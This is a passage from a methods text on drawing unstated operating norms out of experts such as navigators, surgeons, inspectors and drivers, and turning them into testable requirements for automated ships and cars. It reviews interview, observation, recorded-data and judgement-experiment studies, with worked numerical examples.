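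Semi-structured interviews work well for learning a trade's vocabulary and deciding which norms deserve more attention. Their weakness is that the expert can speak in generalities for the whole interview.

### The critical decision method

In the critical decision method, the interviewer keeps the expert focused on one real incident. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor developed the method from an older technique for collecting reports of critical incidents, adding prepared questions, called probes, about matters such as the cues the expert relied on and whether the situation seemed typical (*Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, 1989).

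The interview goes over the same incident several times. First the expert picks an event in which her own decisions mattered and describes it from beginning to end. The analyst then draws up a timeline and asks her to correct it. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US health research agency AHRQ, recommends including what the person perceived and thought as well as outward events such as alarms. Next the analyst asks about each decision on the timeline, with questions such as "Where did you get this information?" On the last pass, the analyst changes the facts and asks what the expert would have done.

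Suppose a ferry navigator is retelling an evening crossing and says of a yacht she met, "I keep well clear of them." The analyst asks how far away the yacht was when she passed it. "Half a mile, or a bit over," she says. The analyst asks what she would have done if there had only been room for a quarter of a mile. "I'd have slowed down, because our wash would have thrown them about." The analyst asks to what speed, and she says, "Eight knots, say." Then the analyst asks whether she has ever passed that close without slowing. "Once," she says. "I had a tanker right behind me and it couldn't have stopped."

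"I keep well clear" has now become:

- Condition: the ferry is going to pass within half a nautical mile of a yacht.
- Action: slow to 8 knots or less before passing.
- Exception: another ship is so close astern that slowing down would be dangerous.

Besides a collision, the navigator was worried about her ship's wash, which the analyst might not have guessed. A ship with a different hull might therefore need a different speed. The analyst deliberately suggested no figures, because "Would you say half a mile?" would have been easier to answer but a yes would have been much weaker evidence. Even so, these numbers come from one person's memory of one evening, and the analyst still has to find out how close "right behind me" is.

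Interviewing experts about critical incidents is biased towards dramatic events. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support* asked ten specialists each to describe a recent complex case. This is a good way to learn how people handle difficulty, but most operating norms apply on ordinary days. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* therefore replaced the critical incident with charts of busy but normal situations in anaesthesia and asked experts to reflect on those.

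Retold incidents are also hard to compare because each expert describes a different one, so differences between their accounts may come from the incidents rather than the experts. To find out whether experts agree, an analyst can give them all the same scenario. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, anaesthesiologists went through simulated emergencies and were then interviewed. The researchers analysed 64 transcripts and found that individual doctors interpreted and managed the same case differently.

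A scenario can even bring out cues that people sense with their bodies. Christiansen (2025), in *Human Expertise as Technology*, asked three Norwegian chief engineers to imagine walking into a familiar engine room and realising that something was wrong, with no alarm sounding. They described faults they had noticed through sound, heat, smell and vibration before the ship's monitoring system detected them. One engineer could tell whether the ventilation was working properly from the force it took to open the engine-room door. That force depends on the difference in air pressure across the door, which a sensor can measure. All three were teaching marine engineering by then, so they had practice at putting such things into words. Serving engineers might have said less.

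### Thinking aloud and watching a recording

In a think-aloud session, the expert says whatever is going through her mind while she does the task, and the analyst speaks mostly to remind her to keep talking. The method suits quick, routine decisions that nobody would remember as an incident, and it shows the order in which the expert takes in information. On a real ship's bridge, the talking could interfere with radio calls and orders, so a simulator is usually better.

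In self-confrontation, the analyst records the expert at work and plays the recording back soon afterwards, pausing at interesting points to ask what the expert was looking at or expecting to happen. The questions don't interrupt the work, and the recording preserves details of timing that people forget. However, the expert knows the outcome by the time she is questioned, and may overestimate how much she foresaw.

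*Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) also used video clips as memory aids, in interviews with nine heart surgery specialists, and compiled a list of 137 distinct mental processes involved in a bypass operation. The study had no comparison group who saw no clips, so it's hard to say how many of these the video helped to uncover.

### Repertory grids and card sorting

Some methods have the expert compare cases, so she doesn't need to explain herself at length. For a repertory grid, the analyst names three situations and asks in what way two of them are alike and different from the third. A navigator who is thinking of a ferry, an anchored tanker and a yacht race might answer that the first two are predictable and the yachts are erratic. This contrast becomes a scale, and more sets of three produce more scales. The navigator then rates every situation on every scale, including one for how she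 handled it. An invented grid might look like this:

| Encounter | Predictable (1) to erratic (5) | Room to turn (1) to hemmed in (5) | Kept speed (1) to slowed a lot (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry in open water | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yacht race | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Tug and tow in a channel | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Anchored tanker | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fishing boats at night | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The ratings for "erratic" differ from those for slowing down by a total of only 1 point over the five encounters. For "hemmed in", the total is 7. So this navigator's speed seems to depend more on how predictable the other vessels are than on how much room she has, although she talked mainly about room when asked. Five encounters are far too few to prove this, but they give the analyst good reason to ask her next what makes a boat erratic. An answer such as "she's changed course twice in the last few minutes" is close to a predicate.

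In card sorting, each card describes a situation, and the expert puts the cards she would handle the same way into one pile. The analyst can then count how many experts put each pair of cards together. If nine out of ten navigators group a yacht under sail with a fishing boat hauling its nets, they probably share a category, even if they have no word for it. But a card describes only what the analyst thought to include. If the experts rely on something else, such as the way a vessel is moving, the piles will not show it.

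### How much experts leave out

Several studies have examined what surgeons omit when they explain their work. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons with a reputation as outstanding teachers. Each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and was told to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory, and then an interviewer went through the video with them and asked about their decisions.

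From these interviews, the team made a checklist of 26 essential steps and 16 decision points. It then counted how many of them each surgeon had mentioned while teaching:

| Surgeon | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Decision points mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The last column matters most for verification because a formal requirement has to specify when a ship should turn, not how to turn it. These surgeons left out between 57% and 75% of the decision points.

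Sullivan and colleagues had no independent list of correct steps, so they built their checklist from interviews with the same three surgeons. Any step that all three left out of the interviews is missing from the checklist, which makes the surgeons' accounts look more complete than they were. On the other hand, a teacher may skip a step on purpose to avoid overloading a beginner, although the instruction to be thorough was meant to prevent this.

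*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports similar omissions for cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck. The researchers interviewed six surgeons to build a list of 46 items and compared it with how three of the six had taught the operation. On average, the three had omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In the interviews, the surgeons described an average of 20 items (44% of the list) before they were prompted and 31 in total afterward.

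The prompted surgeons still missed a third of the list, which is one reason to interview more than one expert. If three experts each mention 66% of the items and their omissions are independent, together they will cover 1 − 0.34³, or 96%. If each mentions only 27% of the decisions, as in the teaching sessions, they will cover 61%. The real figures are probably lower, because experts tend to omit the same items.

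### Which methods yield more

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* compares the same surgeons with and without probing, so it is good evidence for probing. Evidence that one interview method works better than another is much harder to find. Among the health studies covered by *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, 73 used interviews and ten used thinking aloud, but only two compared interview results with a gold standard for the procedure.

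*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* provides one of the more direct comparisons. Ten trauma surgeons described how to insert an emergency shunt. Four worked from memory alone, five had visual aids and surgical instruments, and one, chosen at random, gave a cognitive task analysis interview. The interview produced a more complete and accurate description than those from the unaided surgeons, who left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Handling the instruments also helped. But only one surgeon was interviewed, so the result could partly reflect that surgeon's talent for explaining.

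Longer lists of steps are also not necessarily better, because an expert under questioning might make up a plausible step. However, *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which learners taught from such interviews did better than others by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. That would be unlikely if experts had made up most of the extra steps. Even a mostly useful list could still include a wrong threshold, which matters because verification depends on thresholds.

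Clewley, Dodd and colleagues, in *Eliciting Expert Knowledge to Inform Training Design*, reviewed 20 papers on how to elicit expert decision-making in complex, fast-changing work. They found no gold-standard method and recommend combining several. For bomb disposal, they propose starting with documents, then using a repertory grid and a critical decision interview, and finally having experts think aloud in simulated scenarios. This order makes sense because each stage provides material for the next, but they had not yet tried it.

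Combining methods takes time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their analysis and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for every hour of expertise captured. At that rate, one-hour interviews with eight navigators would require 240 to 280 hours of work, or six to seven working weeks.

### Whether to believe the answers

Besides leaving things out, experts can be wrong about why they do what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own judgements. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have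 affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with plausible theories, which are sometimes right.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of such reports depends on what the researcher asks and when. In their account, people can report what they are attending to while they do a task, or just after it. They can't report what they never attended to, and if asked for it anyway, they will infer an answer. The shoppers had paid no attention to position, so a question about their reasons could only produce a guess. Ericsson and Simon also held that thinking aloud may slow people down but doesn't change the course of their thinking, whereas having to explain themselves can.

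The two sides disagree about how much to trust verbal reports in general, but an analyst can follow the advice of both. "The yacht turned towards me" is something a navigator may well have noticed at the time, so it is fairly good evidence. "I slowed down because of my wash" is an explanation, which the analyst should treat as a hypothesis. She can test it, for instance, by asking whether the navigator would still slow down if the yacht were at the same distance but unaffected by wash.

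Ericsson and Simon's account also explains why the surgeons left out so much. Practice makes a skill automatic, so experts attend to fewer of its steps than beginners do and have less to report. Someone a few years into the job may therefore describe some steps better than the most senior person on the panel, so it can be worth interviewing both.

### Misunderstandings as clues

Experts also leave knowledge unstated because they assume the analyst already has it. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, found that moments of confusion are a good place to look for such knowledge. One of them played the analyst in 34 interviews with 18 people who had ideas for new software. Eleven were specialists in fields such as medicine and art history, and seven were software engineers. The team collected 232 remarks that the analyst had found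 ambiguous because he couldn't make sense of them, saw more than one meaning, or took the wrong one.

One customer, a property valuer, said she looked at what neighbouring buildings had rented for. The analyst was puzzled because he thought her job was to estimate selling prices. When he asked, she explained that a property's value also depends on the rent it could earn. She had never mentioned this rule, probably because everyone in her profession knows it.

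In the interviews with specialists, 61% of the ambiguous remarks led to unspoken knowledge about the customer's field, and only 4% led to nothing new. In the interviews with software engineers, 59% of such remarks led to unspoken requirements for the product. Ferrari and colleagues made these judgements themselves and warn against reading the figures as proof. They define tacit knowledge more broadly than Polanyi does, as anything the customer knows but doesn't pass on, for whatever reason. Much of it is what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people can state once somebody asks the right question.

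The figures include only the misunderstandings that were noticed. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for movement that "can change", and the analyst thought she meant its speed. Much later, she happened to describe a sequence of directions, and he realized she had meant the direction. Without that description, he would have confidently written down the wrong requirement.

A drawback of preparing well is that an analyst who knows the sea will hear "close" or "small craft" and supply a meaning without noticing. She can guard against this by repeating the navigator's statement in her own words, with a number in it, and seeing whether the navigator objects. When something confuses her, she should say so at once instead of looking it up later.

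### From an inspector's fingertip to a decision rule

Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021), in *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design*, combined most of these methods and produced rules that a programmer could use. They worked at a Canadian plant that overhauls aircraft engines, where inspectors decide whether a worn part is acceptable, repairable or unserviceable. Engineers wanted to automate some of this work, but the manual didn't give criteria for every class of defect. One engineer said of the missing criteria, "If we have this information, we'll code it."

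The researchers held 26 interviews with inspectors, averaging about half an hour each. They also watched inspectors at work, asked them to think aloud, and logged what they did and said minute by minute. Where the log was unclear, they went back to the inspector for a self-confrontation interview.

In one set of experiments, two experienced inspectors first measured and recorded every defect on five engine parts. Other inspectors then examined the parts while thinking aloud. Because the researchers already knew the defects, they could ask about one that an inspector had passed over. They could also withhold a piece of information and see how the decision changed, which is a "what if" probe with a real object instead of an imagined one.

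Inspectors distinguish a nick from a dent partly by touch. A nick pushes material up along its edge, which they feel with a finger or a stylus, whereas a dent usually has no raised edge. The limits depend on the type of defect, so a nick and a dent with the same depth and width may differ in whether they can be repaired. "It feels like a nick" becomes a predicate about the height of the metal around the mark, which a scanner could measure.

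The interviews also revealed that before ordering a repair, inspectors check whether one already planned for the part will also remove the defect, because every polish takes off some metal and shortens the part's life. This norm might be written as the rule "if a defect is repairable and no planned operation will remove it, add an operation that will."

During the think-aloud sessions, Cabour and colleagues asked some questions of the kind that Ericsson and Simon trust, such as "What are you thinking right now?", and others that called for an explanation, such as "How did you come to this decision?" The resulting rules probably mix what inspectors attended to with what they believe about their own reasoning. Inspectors also make mistakes. Cabour and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 30% for visual inspection, and a system that copied inspectors perfectly would copy their errors. The study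 covered three components out of more than a thousand, and the researchers had not yet tested whether a machine following the rules would reach the right decisions.

### Language models as interviewers and assistants

A language model can help prepare an interview, support the interviewer during it, or conduct it alone. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, tested the first two uses in 43 practice interviews about consumer apps. In 21 of them, untrained interviewers used a script written by a model. During the interview, the software showed which topics they had covered and suggested follow-up questions on request. In the other 22, the interviewers had an hour of training and wrote their own scripts.

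The assisted interviewers covered fewer topics than the others, an average of 9.6 compared with 14.5, but asked roughly three times as many follow-up questions on each. A program then extracted the goals that users had expressed, and 65% of those from the assisted interviews were concrete and low-level, compared with 60% from the others. For an analyst who needs conditions and exceptions, the extra depth is worth covering fewer topics.

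The suggested questions seem to have contributed little to this. Interviewers asked around 700 follow-up questions but used only 28 of the 140 suggestions word for word. They rated the topic tracker much more highly than the suggestions. Half found the software distracting. The model's scripts grouped a similar number of questions under half as many topics, which alone may have encouraged people to stay on a subject longer.

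Because one group had the software and the other had the training, the experiment can't show what the software would add for a trained interviewer. The assisted interviews were also much longer and produced fewer goals per turn of conversation. The scripts' marks, 93 out of 100 against 75, are less impressive than they look because the researchers based both the model's instructions and the marking scheme partly on the same literature. All the interviewees were ordinary app users, and someone who books holidays online can describe what she wants more easily than a navigator can describe what she does without thinking.

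The software also worked only from transcribed speech, so it would miss a navigator's sketch on a chart or the hand movement that goes with "about like that". Other researchers have built systems that conduct whole interviews, but Singhal and colleagues kept a person in charge. Their results don't yet justify letting a model interview navigators alone.

Models may be more useful for finding questions the analyst hasn't thought of. Marron and Harel (2026), in *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems*, had people and two language models, ChatGPT 6 and Claude Opus 5.5, criticise videos of robots and look for unstated assumptions. The models typically produced 10 to 20 points per video, some of which people had missed at first. For a robot that kills weeds with a laser, one model's output included the question of how the robot checks its work, since heat damage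 takes time to show. People also caught things the models missed, partly because the models processed only about one frame per second. These are early results, without a systematic count of who found what. Still, an analyst could easily run a video of a ship entering harbour through a model before an interview and bring the best questions along.

### Signs that an interview has failed

An interview can be friendly, last an hour and yield nothing that an analyst can use. If it produces only a thin set of rules, the job looks simple. Christiansen quotes a warning by the researcher David Woods that if the analysis is shallow and misses the subtlety of the skill, designers will find it easier to dismiss the importance of the human operator.

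Textbook answers are the easiest sign to recognise. If the navigator's account of safe speed lists visibility, traffic density and stopping distance in roughly the order of Rule 6, she is probably reciting the rule. She may be nervous or think the analyst is checking up on her. Asking about the last time she slowed down usually helps, because she can't answer that from the rule book.

Another bad sign is a norm stated without exceptions, such as "I always slow down in fog." The statement may be true, but most working norms have exceptions, and a formal requirement that omits them will classify good navigation as a violation. The analyst can ask when the navigator last saw a colleague she respects do otherwise, since people are often more willing to talk about a colleague's departure from the rules than about their own.

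Notes that record many actions but few decisions are also a concern, because the surgeons left out so many of their decisions. For each action, the analyst can ask what the expert would have to have seen to act differently.

Finally, the expert may give no numbers, only words like "early", "close" and "slow". If the analyst presses for a general figure, the expert often says "it depends" or gives a round number from the manual. It works better to ask how far away the yacht was that evening, or to use a reference point from the expert's surroundings, as the forecaster did with the tenth floor. If the navigator says she starts slowing when she loses sight of the breakwater light, the analyst can measure the distance on a chart.

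## Observation, recorded behaviour and judgement experiments

Even a good interview reveals only what the expert can put into words and thinks worth mentioning. To learn more, the analyst can watch the work, study records of it, or run experiments in which people judge examples. These methods show what people do, see or prefer, but the analyst still has to decide how much of that a machine should copy.

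### Watching surveyors at work

DNV, a company that certifies ships, has about 1,000 surveyors who board and inspect vessels. When DNV was replacing the software they use to plan inspections and report faults, its developers held a three-day workshop with fifty surveyors. The same group then tried out new features in video calls every two or three months.

Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, looked for what this had missed. They interviewed four developers, two managers and three surveyors. They also spent more than 80 hours with seven surveyors at work, crawling through storage tanks and driving for hours to remote ports. They sorted what they found into a grid:

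| | Developers know | Developers don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyors know | Known knowns: surveyors want the new software to resemble the old | Unknown knowns: surveyors discuss hard problems by phone and avoid the chat function built for this |
| Surveyors don't know | Known unknowns: developers realise they have never seen an inspection and are guessing | Unknown unknowns: inspections are full of short, unpredictable waits that the software doesn't suit |

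A surveyor might have to wait while the crew measured the gas in a tank, and would use the time to record faults. Recording them in the software took so many taps that surveyors took photographs or scribbled notes instead. Observation revealed this problem, which a desk test could easily have missed because the function itself worked.

"Unknown" is a slightly odd label here, since the surveyors knew that they waited. They left the waiting out because they simplified their work when describing it. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge.

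Other knowledge was harder to identify. One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding to check all the lights certified for explosive atmospheres, and then found many other faults. He attributed the decision to experience, things he had noticed on the way in, and a "gut feeling". Sporsem and colleagues list clues that surveyors notice, such as fresh paint, a tidy deck, the condition of the lights, and signs of stress in the captain and crew. An analyst could turn some of these into predicates, but she couldn't tell from watching one inspection which clue led the surveyor to check the lights, or whether he would have found as many faults by starting elsewhere. To find out, she could show surveyors pictures of the same ship with one clue changed.

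Surveyors also drink coffee with the captain and talk about the day's plans. This apparent break helps them do the inspection, because a friendly crew opens hatches and stops maintenance jobs to let them in. An analyst who wrote requirements for an inspection robot from the checklists alone would leave this out.

Observation requires travel, protective equipment and working time. Sporsem and colleagues argue that a few days of it could have saved the developers many hours, but they measured neither the resources it took nor the potential saving. The comparison with the workshop is also a little unfair, because the workshop was about software, while the observers looked at the whole job.

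People may also behave differently when someone is watching. A navigator might follow the manual more closely than usual when an analyst is on the bridge. The analyst can check for this in the ship's log. If the ship slows down for fog only when the analyst is aboard, the navigator was following the manual during those visits rather than the usual norm.

Observation is also a poor way to learn about rare events. If a navigator has to make an emergency turn once every 500 hours on average, an analyst who watches for 80 hours has only a 15% chance of seeing one. She would need about 1,500 hours for a 95% chance, and to cover that many hours she has to use records.

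### What navigators tell each other by radio

Some of the most useful records are of conversations that did not involve a researcher. Bailey, Winchester and Ellis (2025), in *What is your intention?*, analysed 1,431 radio conversations between ships in the Dover Strait. Two researchers had listened around the clock for a week in 2004, and again in 2005 and 2007. They wrote down the conversations by hand and sketched the ships' positions from the radar. About nine in ten conversations were about avoiding a collision.

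Officers most often called to check that the other ship would do what the rules required. Some calls also revealed a standard the officer was applying. In one, an officer asked when the other ship would turn and was told it was turning now, but still complained that a passing distance of 0.3 nautical miles "is not enough". The collision regulations contain no such figure, and no interviewer had suggested it.

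The analyst learns from this that 0.3 miles was too close for that officer in that encounter, but not what distance would have been enough. She could look for similar encounters that passed without complaint, at 0.6 miles for example, and place the limit somewhere between the two distances. However, officers may dislike a pass and say nothing, so silence is weaker evidence than a complaint.

The calls also include exceptions to the rules. The rules require two ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard, but one officer proposed that both turn to port. The other objected, then agreed after hearing that there was a small ship to starboard. In another call, an officer who wanted to overtake asked the ship ahead to move over by a couple of degrees because a third vessel was in the way. The rules require the ship ahead to hold its course, but its officer agreed at once. A formal requirement based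 only on the written rules would count both agreements as violations, although Bailey and colleagues regard them as arguably good seamanship.

British maritime authorities, however, advise against negotiating by radio like this. Officers may reach the wrong ship, misunderstand what they have agreed, or lose time talking, and the researchers heard examples of all three. So the recordings show that the practice is common, but not whether it is a good one.

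The conversations are also a biased sample. Ships that pass smoothly often have no reason to talk, so doubtful and crowded encounters are overrepresented. The sample is also old. In 2004, equipment that displays the names of nearby ships had just become compulsory, and officers were still working out how to use it. An analyst today would need newer recordings, ideally matched with ships' tracks to include encounters where nobody spoke.

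### Reading a threshold from a distribution

Sensors can record far more behaviour than a person can write down. In naturalistic driving studies, people drive their usual routes in cars fitted with recording equipment. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (Huang, Zhang and Peng, 2018) uses such data from around Ann Arbor, Michigan, to find out how a self-driving car should behave to fit in with local traffic.

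One thing they measured was time headway, the gap to the car in front divided by the follower's speed. They collected 161,009 stretches of driving in which one car followed another, using 98 cars with cameras, and calculated each driver's average headway. On highways, the results were as follows, with the gap worked out for a speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h):

| Percentile of drivers | Average headway | Gap at 30 m/s |
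|---|---|---|
| 25th | 1.21 s | 36 m |
| 50th | 1.39 s | 42 m |
| 75th | 1.60 s | 48 m |

An analyst sets a threshold by picking a row. Three quarters of these drivers would pass if she required an average headway of at least 1.21 seconds, but only a quarter would if she required 1.60 seconds. She can't choose between them from the data alone, because the choice depends on how many current drivers she is prepared to call unsafe. Longer gaps give a car more time to stop but reduce the number of cars a road can carry. Crash statistics could show how much safety each extra tenth of a second adds, but someone would still have to decide whether it was worth the delay.

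This value judgement is easy to miss when it is expressed as a percentage. Huang and colleagues also recorded 422,249 cases of a car moving into the lane ahead of another. They note that a limit set at 90% of human lane changes, which rules out only the closest tenth, would let a robot driver start one on a highway with as little as 17 metres between the cars. At 30 metres per second, a car covers that distance in less than 0.6 seconds. A 70% limit would raise the minimum to about 45 metres.

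The statistic also has to match the temporal operator. The headways in the table are averages for each driver, while a requirement that begins with "always" applies at every moment. Huang and colleagues also calculated the headway that each driver went below only 2.5% of the time, which averaged 0.44 seconds on highways. Nearly every driver would therefore break "always keep at least 1.21 seconds" at some point, including drivers whose average headway is well above 1.21 seconds. The analyst can instead set a minimum for the average, or allow a shorter headway for a few seconds after another car cuts in.

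Finally, a percentile depends on which situations the analyst groups together. The 2021 text of UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, requires a headway of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Three quarters of the Michigan drivers average less than that on highways. On local roads, where speeds are lower, only about 12% do, according to the curve that Huang and colleagues fitted. The 1.6-second minimum is therefore strict compared with highway driving but lenient compared with local driving. If a threshold changes a lot when the analyst splits the data by road, weather or employer, it probably needs another predicate.

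### Finding conventions by breaking them

Some norms are hard to see in records because everyone follows them. One way to expose such a norm is to have someone who doesn't know it attempt the work, and see where the result differs from the experts'.

Programmers on a project follow many conventions that they never write down, and AI coding agents break them. To recover these conventions, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, deleted the code inside a project's existing functions and had an agent rewrite it from a description. They then ran the old and new versions on the same inputs. Where the outputs differed, the agent tried again, up to three times. Finally, it recorded the convention it had missed, when the convention applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score.

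In one project, the code that handled search queries first put them into a standard template. The stored documents had to go into the same template or the search would work badly, but nobody had written this down in the project. An agent that had read all the relevant code still left the step out, and its version ran without an error message.

The agent solved 19% of a set of programming tasks without the recovered conventions and 32% with them. When it extracted conventions by reading the code instead of attempting to write it, it solved 27%, so reading alone gave much of the benefit. Two engineers checked 75 of the conventions and rated them 4.3 out of 5 on average for truthfulness, but only 3.6 for how well the evidence could be traced.

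An analyst could try something similar at sea by replaying recorded encounters with a simple autopilot that follows only the written rules. She could then ask the navigator about each moment when the autopilot did something different. A difference doesn't necessarily reflect a norm, though. Jiang and colleagues treat the existing code as correct, so their method would record an old bug as a convention. An analyst who treated every navigator's track as correct would make the same mistake.

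### Asking people which behaviour is better

In a judgement experiment, people only have to recognise which of two behaviours is better, without explaining a norm or following it. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) made simulated videos of a car driving through 92 traffic situations in several ways. Sixty-five experienced drivers, recruited online, watched pairs of videos of the same situation and picked the one with more reasonable driving. They judged 1,682 pairs, with about 24 judgements per pair.

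The team combined the judgements with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each video a strength s. The model predicts that people will choose A over B with probability

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If three quarters of people choose A over B, A is three times as strong as B. If two thirds choose B over C, B is twice as strong as C. A should then be six times as strong as C, and 6/7 of people (86%) should choose it over C. If most of them choose C, a single scale of "reasonable" doesn't fit their judgements, and they may be applying more than one norm.

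Helou and colleagues then tested a rulebook, a list of 14 driving rules in order of priority, which specialists had written without seeing the judgements. To compare two videos, a program finds the most important rule that the car breaks in each. It ranks higher the video in which that rule is less important or, if the rule is the same in both, the video in which the car breaks it by less. The rulebook's rankings matched the crowd's on 79% of the pairs it could rank.

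The disagreements were more useful than the score because they revealed particular faults in the rules. One rule sets a minimum distance from pedestrians on the pavement. In one pair, one car changed lanes to keep that distance, while the other stayed in its lane and broke the rule. All 14 people who judged the pair preferred the car that stayed in its lane, so the distance was probably too large. In another pair, 33 of 34 people preferred a slow car to a much faster one, although the slow car committed the larger violation of the rule on distance from pedestrians in the road.

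Some invented figures show how this could lead to a better requirement. Suppose the required distance is 1 metre plus 0.1 metres for each metre per second of speed. A car passing a pedestrian at 5 m/s must then leave 1.5 metres, and one passing at 15 m/s must leave 2.5. If the slow car leaves 1.2 metres and the fast one 2.3, they fall short by 0.3 and 0.2 metres, so the fast car ranks higher. Doubling the speed allowance to 0.2 raises the required distances to 2 and 4 metres and the shortfalls to 0.8 and 1.7, so the slow car now ranks higher, as it did in the crowd's judgement.

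Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used the same judgements to test a newer rulebook, which matched 81% of them. They also showed that a rule's wording can matter, since requiring only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road changed the result for 69 pairs. In another situation, where several pedestrians walked up close to the car, the rulebook ranked swerving higher because it kept the required distance. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem. A better rule would distinguish between a car approaching a pedestrian and a pedestrian approaching a car.

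Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining 20% to differences between people, since the typical participant agreed with the combined verdict only 84% of the time. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because the rulebook that Helou and colleagues tested was wrong 13% of the time even where more than nine in ten people agreed, and even with a small decision tree to settle the pairs it couldn't rank. Those errors are a good place to look for missing rules.

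Some questions also shouldn't be left to a crowd. Helou and colleagues trained several models to predict the judgements without a fixed order of rules. In one pair, where the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, two of these models ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better outcome. Most people had chosen the opposite, but the models learned only general patterns from the data, and nothing in their training ruled out this ranking. The rulebook always puts the pedestrian first. It was also sometimes unclear from the videos whether a collision had happened, and people can't easily judge speed or comfort from a simulation.

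This kind of experiment could take fairly little of navigators' time. Eight navigators could each judge 50 pairs of replayed encounters in about an hour, giving 400 judgements. Helou and colleagues recommend also asking people to comment on each choice, which would help the analyst identify the missing predicate.

### Measuring what people can see

Navigators have to notice a small boat before they can apply any norm to it. Few could say exactly how much haze they can see through, but an experiment can measure it. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* to write requirements for software that recognises objects in images. Their principle is that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the software's either.

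About 2,000 people looked at photographs and said whether each contained a car. Some photographs were unaltered, and others had one of eight changes, such as added frost, blur or brightness. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that stopped people from processing it further. The team scored the change in each photograph on a scale from 0 to 1, based on an established measure of perceived image quality.

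The researchers then grouped the altered photographs by amount of change and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this point was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that the software must be at least as accurate on frosted images with a change of up to 0.84 as it is on the originals. A second requirement is that frost with a change of up to 0.91 should not alter the software's answers, whether or not they were right.

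None of the 13 image-recognition models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The models did better than this suggests. With one type of noise, a widely used model's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. Passing also requires strong evidence that accuracy hasn't fallen at all, so a model that exactly met the requirement would fail 95% of the time.

For people, by contrast, the default assumption was that a change had no effect unless the data showed otherwise, so a smaller experiment would have made them look more tolerant. If people judge 95% of the originals correctly, their accuracy has to fall to 90% before a standard test detects a drop with 100 judgements in a group, but only to 93.8% with 1,000. The analyst can avoid this by deciding beforehand how large a drop matters, for example two percentage points, and applying the same limit to people and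 machines.

The requirement also depends on the conditions of the experiment. A lookout has much longer than a fifth of a second to study a shape in the haze, so limits based on such a short glance may be too lenient for a machine. Hu and colleagues found different limits for a second set of photographs with lower resolution, and warn that the figures apply only to images like those the participants saw.

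### The competent and careful driver

British law defines dangerous driving as driving that falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply this standard after the event, with witnesses and arguments on both sides, but a regulator who must approve an automated car before anyone has driven it needs a more exact one.

UN Regulation 157 uses the same standard. Where it sets no specific rule for avoiding a collision, an automated driving system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex gives two mathematical models of such a driver, as guidance on which collisions the system should be able to prevent. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) describe and test both models in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*.

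The simpler model works as follows when another car cuts in:

- The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane before the model driver starts to respond.
- The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds.
- Braking reaches its full strength of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

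These figures determine which crashes count against the manufacturer. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s and a car doing 20 m/s cuts in ahead of it, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The gap closes by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes, by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by a final 3.9 metres before the speeds match. The model driver needs a gap of about 21 metres when the other car starts to leave its lane. If the model driver reacted half a second later, it would need 26 metres. A crash that began with a gap of 23 metres would therefore be judged preventable under the original model but excusable under the slower one.

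Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no source or reasons for these values, although a Japanese car industry document provides some background. The second model in the annex brakes gently as a risk develops and harder if a collision becomes imminent, which is closer to how a defensive driver behaves.

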